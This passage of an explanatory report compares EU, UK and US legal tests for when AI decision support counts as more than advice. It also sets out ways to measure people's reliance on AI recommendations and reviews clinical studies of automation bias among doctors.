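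The Act leaves some uncertainty about scores that one company sells to another. The CJEU gave its SCHUFA judgment after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. A British credit agency could argue that the lender alone takes the decision, and that what matters is how closely the lender's staff were involved.

### Four criteria for clinical software in the US

US law on clinical software turns on whether the software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition, which means its provider does not need FDA clearance for it. The FDA set out how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software must meet four criteria:

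1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
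4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the provider does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

Software can fail the inputs criterion even if a doctor carefully checks its answers. For example, a program that marks suspicious areas on X-rays is a device even if a radiologist examines every mark. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the recommendations criterion.

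The independent-review criterion is the closest to a test of who decides. To help software meet it, the FDA recommends that the provider identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how developers built and tested it. The software should also show the health professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The size of the training set does not give the doctor a basis for disagreeing with a suggestion. The program is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables drove its suggestions, and lacks details needed to judge whether its results apply to other patients.

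People may not read an explanation they are given, just as Skitka's students followed wrong directives despite having reliable gauges. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. But the criterion concerns what the provider intends the software to enable, so a product could meet it even if the doctors at a particular hospital never open the explanation.

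### Single recommendations

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score or one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness* notes that the 2026 guidance removed the language about risk scores. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the recommendations criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

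For instance, a program can recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The program is still legally a device, and the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules. If the program also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose an infection, it fails the inputs criterion, so the FDA's leniency does not apply.

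There is a good case for the change. Padding a list with inferior drugs to satisfy a rule does not help the doctor think, and a doctor can accept the first item on a ranked list as readily as a lone recommendation. But a single answer does not prompt the doctor to consider an alternative. Providers also initially judge whether only one option is appropriate, and they may be wrong about patients with unusual combinations of illnesses.

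### The same prediction with less time

The leniency does not cover time-critical decisions. A professional who must act urgently probably lacks time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA considers automation bias stronger in such situations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device.

The FDA gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. The software uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test result for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA then considers software with the same functionality that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), identifies the criteria that separate the two.

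| Criterion | Future cardiovascular events | An event within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met: the BNP result is a single laboratory value | Met |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations | Not met: it gives one specific output | Not met, for the same reason |
| Independent review | Met, if the provider explains the basis | Not met: too little time to review it |
| Result | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | A device under active FDA oversight |

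If each version displays a risk of 8%, a doctor who sees the long-term figure can compare it with a clinical guideline, ask about family history and discuss treatment at the next appointment. A doctor who sees the 24-hour figure has to decide immediately whether to admit the patient, and may have the same explanation on the screen but no time to use it.

Until this year the FDA dealt with urgency under the recommendations criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the move to the independent-review criterion and concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged. However, the new leniency applies only to software that fails the recommendations criterion alone, so the move prevents providers of urgent software from using it to avoid oversight.

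Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA would apply the leniency to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Yet it classes software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical without stating what period the prediction covers. A provider whose software predicts events over the next week or month therefore cannot be sure whether the FDA would class that software as time-critical.

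Classifying urgent software as a device adds another safeguard, because the FDA can then demand evidence that the software is safe and effective. Classification does not give the doctor more time, but the safeguard makes sense where the doctor will probably follow the answer.

### What the tests share and miss

A human's presence is not enough under any of these tests to show that a system only advises. The tests differ in what evidence decides the question and in what follows when a system does more than advise.

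| Test | Main evidence | Consequence if the system is more than advice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the recipient relies on the score | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | Intended task, influence on the outcome, any profiling | High-risk duties |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement in the particular decision | Safeguards for the person affected |
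| FDA criteria | Intended use, type of input, information supplied, urgency | Regulation as a medical device |

A provider can apply a test based on intended use before anyone gets hurt, but the test doesn't account for conditions that change after the sale. If a hospital cuts the time for reviewing each recommendation from ten minutes to one, its doctors may no longer actually be making the decisions, even though the provider's intentions and documents remain the same. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the product's legal classification to show that its doctors decide.

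Looking at what recipients do avoids this problem but tends to happen late. No court examined how lenders used SCHUFA's scores until OQ had been refused a loan, complained and sued. The Wiesbaden court referred the case in October 2021, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Many people in OQ's position never learn that a score was involved, let alone sue.

The tests also deal poorly with omission errors. Under the FDA's criteria, a program that warns of dangerous drug interactions can escape regulation as a device if the doctor can review the basis for its warnings. When the program fails to warn, the doctor has nothing to review. Article 22 has a similar gap. If a system selects some benefit claimants for extra help and an official never looks at the rest, a claimant who was passed over may struggle to identify a decision to contest.

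Software that the law treats as advisory can still give bad advice. The FDA's exclusion requires a provider to explain how it tested the software, but the FDA does not check before sale whether the recommendations are accurate. In August 2026 the FDA sought comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework assesses risk on two scales, one for how independently a device acts and the other for how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. With separate scales, a regulator could demand strong evidence of accuracy from an advice-only system whose mistakes could kill someone.

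## Measuring how far people rely on the answers

EU judges ask whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and the test in British law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. To answer with evidence, organisations usually start with figures they already have, such as how often staff agree with the system or override it (decide against its recommendation). But these figures can't show whether staff rely on the system too much. Judging that requires knowing which answers were right and what staff would have decided on their own.

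### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a system recommends approving or refusing 1,000 claims and is right about 950 of them. One official reads every file and overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations. Another reads nothing and overrides 50 at random to look diligent in the log. Both agree with the system 95% of the time, but the first official gets all 1,000 claims right. The second will on average catch two or three of the errors and reject 47 or 48 good recommendations, which leaves about 905 claims right, fewer than the 950 the system would have got right on its own.

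In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated how accurate people's final yes-or-no decisions can be, given the system's accuracy and how often people agree with it. If a system is right 95% of the time and people agree with it 95% of the time, their final decisions can be anywhere from 90% to 100% accurate. If both figures are 70%, the range is 40% to 100%. The agreement rate is therefore least informative when the system is weak, which is also when it matters most whether people override it.

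People can also agree with a system that has no influence on them. An expert who is right 97% of the time and never looks at the recommendation would match a 95% accurate system in about 92% of yes-or-no cases, if the two make mistakes independently. Spanish police left VioGén's score unchanged in 95% of cases, but in many of those cases officers might have chosen the same level without it.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of excessive reliance. The first is that people accept the system's suggestions more often than the system is right, and the second is that they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The careless official accepted 95% of all suggestions, right or wrong, and so shows neither sign. The third comes from comparing how often people follow wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they follow right advice when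 they would have been wrong. This is a better test, but applying it requires knowing what people thought before they saw the advice.

Asking staff how much they trust the system doesn't help much either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### RAIR and RSR

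Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two fractions that researchers now commonly use. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the system was right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the system right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the system was wrong:

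RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the system wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance (rejecting answers that one should accept), and a low RSR indicates over-reliance (accepting answers that one should reject). Someone who copies every answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while someone who ignores the system has the reverse. A deployer therefore needs both fractions.

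To calculate them, the deployer has to record four things about each case:

- the person's answer before seeing the system's;
- the system's answer;
- the person's final answer;
- the right answer, once somebody can establish it.

Ordinary case files often lack the first item, the person's decision before seeing the recommendation, because the software displays its recommendation as soon as the person opens the case. Without it, when a wrong decision matches a wrong recommendation, nobody can tell whether the recommendation led the person to abandon the right answer or the person would have made the same mistake anyway. The two fractions also leave out every case in which the person initially agreed with the system, since those cases don't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

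Asking people for a first answer takes time, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. The measured influence of the AI's advice may then be lower than in ordinary use. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reduced this problem by leaving two weeks between the two answers. In their study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of consultations, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate advice.

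Estimates like these can be wrong by different amounts, so researchers often use another measure, the weight of advice. It divides how far the person moved by how far the advice was from their first estimate. If a doctor first puts a risk at 20%, the system's answer is 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor didn't move, and 1 means the doctor adopted the system's figure. The weight measures only influence, so it is 0.75 here whether the true risk is 60% and the advice helped, or 20% and the advice made the estimate worse.

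Even RSR does not measure harm. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, and chose the reviews so that the AI advice was wrong half the time. People who saw the advice without explanations had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, so they usually kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Yet their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, because they switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

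### Physicians and an assistant that cites its sources

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, who may not behave like professionals. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

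Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published figures allow a fuller breakdown.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, 17 after wrong advice and six after CORA had confirmed the right answer. The 17 cases amount to 2% of all decisions but 35% of those in which a physician started with a right answer and received wrong advice, so anyone comparing studies needs to check which denominator each one uses.

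Neither fraction includes the 44 cases in which CORA and the physician's first answer were both wrong, and no physician went on to reach the right answer in any of them. CORA was also wrong more often in cases that physicians first got wrong (20%) than in those they first got right (9%). A human check is less useful when the person and the system tend to get the same cases wrong.

CORA was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, though their RSR would then have been zero. In this test, they lost more right answers than they gained by rejecting what CORA said. This doesn't mean they should have deferred, because counting right answers gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a misnamed rash.

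### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The averages conceal a large difference that depended on how physicians rated the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93/121 (77%) | 17/50 (34%) |
| RSR | 8/23 (35%) | 23/25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases. Citations were a reasonable guide, since on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when a majority saw support for its answer and 66% when they didn't. But a passage can discuss the relevant disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues concluded that physicians did not reliably distinguish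 such passages from real support.

This is relevant to the FDA's criterion that a health professional should be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The physicians reviewed that basis passage by passage because the experiment required them to. But the passages came from the same system as the answer, and reading them was no substitute for independent evidence.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 23 cases, one physician's choice changes RSR by more than four percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It is harder to establish that apparent support caused the gap, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already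 found the answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it in them.

The evidence for the gain in accuracy has a similar weakness. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The 44 cases in which nobody recovered suggest that thinking again did little by itself, although CORA's wrong answer may have kept physicians from correcting themselves. The questions were also exam-style, so physicians had no patient to examine and their mistakes could harm nobody.

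CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The researchers chose it because a clinic could run it without sending patient data elsewhere. CORA reached 93% accuracy with GPT-5, which is also no longer current, on the wider set of questions from which they drew the test. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but physicians might also reject fewer of the mistakes it did make.

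### Less resistance and less harm

A calculation shows how these two changes could combine. Suppose people handle 10,000 cases and, working alone, would get 7,000 right. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the system's errors are independent of theirs, although the physicians' results show that they may not be. The RSR values are illustrative and loosely based on CORA's.

| | 90% accurate system | 99% accurate system |
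|---|---|---|
| Cases in which people are first right and the system wrong | 700 | 70 |
| RSR | 65% | 35% |
| Right judgments that people keep | 455 | about 24 |
| Right judgments that people lose | 245 | about 46 |

People resist a much smaller share of the better system's errors, yet those errors lead them to abandon less than a fifth as many right judgments. People would lose fewer right judgments with the better system even if its errors were not independent of theirs. It is 99% accurate, so it makes only 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If all 100 fell where people were right and nobody resisted any, people would lose 100 right judgments, well below the 245 they lose with the less accurate system.

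The advantage would disappear if the better system's rare mistakes did more than about 5.4 times as much harm, on average, as the weaker system's. It also depends on the better system staying 99% accurate. Suppose a hospital starts treating a different group of patients and accuracy falls to 90% without anyone noticing. If staff still have an RSR of 35%, they lose 455 right judgments, far more than staff who had used the weaker system all along. A deployer whose staff have a low RSR can still have good results, but it has to watch the system's accuracy closely because staff will catch few of its mistakes.

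### Planting wrong answers

A deployer could measure RSR in live use by having staff record a first answer in every case. But RSR uses only cases in which the person was right and the system was wrong, and these may be too rare. If staff are right 70% of the time and the system 99%, they make up 0.7% of cases. Estimating an RSR of about 65% to within five percentage points takes roughly 350 such cases, so staff would need to record first answers in about 50,000 cases overall.

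Deployers can make reliance easier to measure by inserting cases with deliberately wrong answers and counting how many of those answers staff reject. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a version called mystery shopping, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Reversing the answers in a few closed cases, as suggested earlier, is a small test of the same type.

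The rejection rate equals RSR only if staff would have got the planted cases right on their own. Otherwise it mixes reliance with lack of knowledge. To separate the two, the deployer can give the same cases to a random group of staff without the system's answer. If 90% of that group get the cases right, but only 60% of those who see the wrong answer do, the 30-point difference shows how much the answer misled people. The deployer should also plant cases in which the system fails to flag a real problem, to test for omission errors.

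Suppose ten benefits officials each receive one planted case a day among their usual 60. After 35 working days, the agency has 350 results. That is roughly enough for an estimate of the whole team, though it may be slightly too few because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Each official has only 35 results, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the agency shouldn't use them to rank or discipline individuals. Planting many more cases would change the behaviour being measured, because officials who meet errors every hour will become more suspicious than usual.

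The main ethical limit is that a planted answer must never affect a real person. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, allows planted anomalies only where they do not harm individuals or operators' performance. A false "no sepsis" message about a patient on a ward would fail that condition even if someone planned to correct it within a minute. Fictional or closed cases are safer, and in live queues the software has to block any action on a planted case. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The tests also take staff time away from real cases.

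The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tested airport screeners this way for years, projecting fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners spot them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that in every year from 2009 to 2014 some airports' results were missing, partly because of incompatible software, and that the TSA had not analysed the rest nationally. In a separate programme, testers tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, and the TSA concluded that screeners' recorded pass rates were probably too high. A deployer should therefore decide in advance who will collect and analyse the results, and have someone outside the tested team check the scoring.

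### Blind re-review

Planted cases show how staff respond to invented errors. To find the errors that staff let through in real cases, a deployer can have a second qualified person decide a sample of those cases without seeing the system's answer or the original decision. A reviewer who knows the answer may be as open to its influence as the first decision-maker was.

Suppose an agency re-reviews 500 of the 9,500 cases in which officials agreed with the system, and confirms that 15 decisions, or 3%, were wrong. It can estimate that about 285 of the 9,500 were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 170 to 465. A sample of 50 would probably have contained at most two errors, too few for a useful estimate. The EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example of a sampling rate, but the number of cases sampled matters more than the percentage. Ten per cent of a small clinic's 200 cases is only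 20. The sample should include refusals and approvals, as well as cases the system never flagged.

Blind re-review measures harm better than it measures reliance, because it can show that a decision was wrong but not whether the official would have decided correctly without the system. Reviewers also make mistakes and differ in judgment. If two reviewers working without the system disagree in 8% of cases, an 8% disagreement with the original decisions is no evidence of over-reliance. The agency should have a third person settle disputed cases before counting them as errors. For some decisions, such as detaining a defendant, even a third person's review won't establish the right answer.

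Reviewing real cases raises different ethical problems from planted tests. The reviewer reads someone's medical or benefits file, so the deployer needs a lawful basis for the review and should hide details the reviewer doesn't need. The deployer also has to correct any wrong decisions the reviewer finds, because an agency that discovers 15 wrongful refusals and only records them as a statistic knowingly leaves 15 people without their money.

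### Time per case

Time logs cover every case with almost no extra work, so sample size is rarely a problem. They are useful for showing that a check could not have happened, as when the benefits official had 16 seconds left for each unread file. The deployer should look at the whole spread of times, because an average of 7.5 minutes can come from a few careful readings and many instant approvals.

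Longer times are harder to interpret. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), slower decisions were associated with better resistance to wrong advice but also with more rejection of right advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make their experts abandon right answers more often, but when experts did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. If a deployer sets a minimum time per case, staff may just leave files open while they do something else. Detailed timing is also a form of surveillance, and staff have reason to object if managers collect the data to check the system and then use it to make them work faster.

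### Who can afford to measure

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether people catch errors. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that staff attended training on automation bias and that a stop button exists, but neither fact shows that anyone catches errors. Tests can show this, but they require time and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

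A small clinic will struggle to collect 350 planted cases or 500 re-reviews. It could share a set of test cases with other clinics that use the same product and pool the results, which would give a usable estimate for the group. Each clinic would still need its own time logs, because the average across 20 clinics could be good even if nobody at one of them has time to read the file.

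## What happens in clinics

Clinicians often follow wrong advice from an AI system even when they have the evidence to reject it, though researchers have shown this mostly by planting the errors themselves. In studies of real patients, the patients have done about as well with AI as without it, or somewhat better. Both findings can be true of the same system, so a hospital choosing a system needs to understand what each kind of study measures.

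### Biased predictions with explanations

In 2022, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues began testing whether an explanation helps clinicians notice a model's bad prediction. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), they gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without the model and six with its predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example so that it rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

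Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The heatmaps could in principle have revealed the bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate, and the table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

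| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps may help a little. But even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians who saw the biased model would have been about four points less accurate than working alone.

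Heatmaps are a crude type of explanation, but written explanations are not obviously safer. Physicians using CORA often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

### Whether experience protects

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting ratings to them, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

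| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the damage done by wrong advice, though people often quote them as a measure of it. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and nobody read the mammograms unaided, so part of each gap is the help that radiologists got from right suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, adds that the figures can't be carried over directly to practice because the system was simulated.

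In a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 scans both with and without AI findings. On some scans, the findings wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only seven when shown the false findings. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19.

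More experienced readers seem less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but the result for the most experienced group comes from a handful of people. In the mammogram study, even experts got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital also can't have its most experienced radiologist read every scan. If it buys a system partly to make up for a shortage of specialists, the people checking the answers may be the ones most likely to follow a wrong one.

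### Training in the use of AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

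The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations that half the doctors received. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received clean recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference in reasoning scores on the other three cases would be about 28 points.

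Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is impossible to say whether the training made them more resistant. It also had no group working without AI, which makes it harder to judge whether the AI did harm overall. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The two trials used different doctors and cases, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the doctors who received flawed advice in half their cases may have diagnosed better than they would have without AI.

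Changing what doctors see may help more than training them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about each recommendation's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Partial influence: anchoring in pathology

In Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour-cell estimates, experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in about 7% of consultations. This is lower than the mammogram figures for wrong suggestions, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 7% is a share of all consultations, including those in which the advice was sound.

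An estimate can also shift without going from right to wrong. Seeing a number pulls people's own estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the system's. The expert's estimate had only slightly more weight than the system's, and the system's share grew under time pressure.

Suppose a laboratory needs at least 20% tumour cells in a sample to run a genetic test. An expert working alone would estimate 14%, but the system displays 30% and the expert settles on 22%. The laboratory then runs a test it should have declined. An override log would record an eight-point disagreement between the expert and the system, which a manager might take as a sign of independence.

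Anchoring can help. If the expert and the system make different mistakes, an estimate between the two will often be closer to the truth than either, and the experts' overall performance improved with the system. The system also offset some of the harm that time pressure did to their unaided work. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the system less. But those who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in a final answer is weak evidence that the doctor reached it independently. The study covered only one visual task, and results may differ in other specialties.

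### Whether doctor and system beat the system alone

Researchers can study how doctors respond to bad advice by planting errors in a system's output. To find out whether doctors and the system work well together, they have to give doctors the system's ordinary output, both good and bad, and compare the scores of the doctors alone, the system alone and the two together.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report an early and much-cited trial of doctors using GPT-4, a model now long out of date. According to a later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a second trial, on decisions about treatment and care, GPT-4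 raised doctors' scores, but they took longer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that doctors with GPT-4 again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. They report the same result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which varied whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of cases where several treatments may be reasonable. It collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 doctors at 98 institutions. The doctors wrote some plans unaided, some with a reference tool that searched the AI's knowledge base, and some with the AI system. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company behind the system. The reference tool alone raised the average score from 53.4 to 61.1, so more than half the benefit came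 from access to the right information.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with the system |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans | 53.4 | 66.3 | 19.1 points above doctors with the system |

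On written cases, doctors mostly do better with a system than without one, but worse than the system does alone. In these tests, departing from the system's answers hurt doctors' results more than it helped.

It would not be safe to conclude that hospitals should leave the doctor out.

A written case already contains facts that, in a clinic, the doctor usually has to think to ask about or check for, and then write down. The scoring also rewards plans that mention everything, which is easier for a language model than for a busy person. Average scores are a poor measure of the rare dangerous answer that a doctor might catch. The trials do undermine the assumption that a doctor's review makes a system's answers more accurate, and a hospital that relies on that assumption should test it.

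### Good advice left unused

Doctors working with an AI system do worse than the system alone partly because they rely on it too little. The clearest evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM*, in which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians in April 2026. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and had physicians, mostly specialists, rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and avoided the harmful ones, with severe errors counting 24 times as much as mild ones.

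Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below leading models working alone. The transcripts suggest this was because physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Combining everything the physicians wrote with everything GPT-5.4 recommended would have scored higher than either alone, evidently because each included useful things the other left out.

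Some of this apparent under-reliance may reflect writing style. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may consider too obvious to write down, and the automated grader was strict about anything left implicit. The physicians who chose to use AI may also have differed from those who didn't, so the larger gap between users and non-users doesn't measure the effect of using it.

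The study also shows why a doctor's veto gives limited protection. Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on the cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which leave the doctor nothing to reject. Even so, following the systems' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in fewer cases (2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system) than taking no action (37%).

Doctors who want a second opinion can also bias it by giving their own view first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 model configurations difficult published cases, together with a simulated clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. Although instructed to do their own analysis, the models included the correct diagnosis less often than when they were given the case alone. The drop was 5.4 percentage points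 on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o, though some newer models barely changed. When a model does echo the doctor, their agreement looks like independent confirmation but partly reflects the doctor's own opinion.

In real clinics, doctors may make little use of an AI's output for more mundane reasons. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, based partly on interviews with 42 Kenyan clinicians, found that technical infrastructure problems were a barrier even at relatively well-equipped clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received an AI report from those of doctors who hadn't. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the reports wholesale, although a report could have changed a few important decisions without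 leaving a pattern in the notes.

### Patient outcomes in Kenyan primary care

The Kenyan clinicians were using AI Consult, a language-model tool built into the electronic records of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the tool runs in the background and checks the clinician's entries at points such as diagnosis and treatment. It shows green if no action is needed, yellow for advice and red for something the clinician has to review. The clinician therefore forms a view first and can usually carry on without reading anything.

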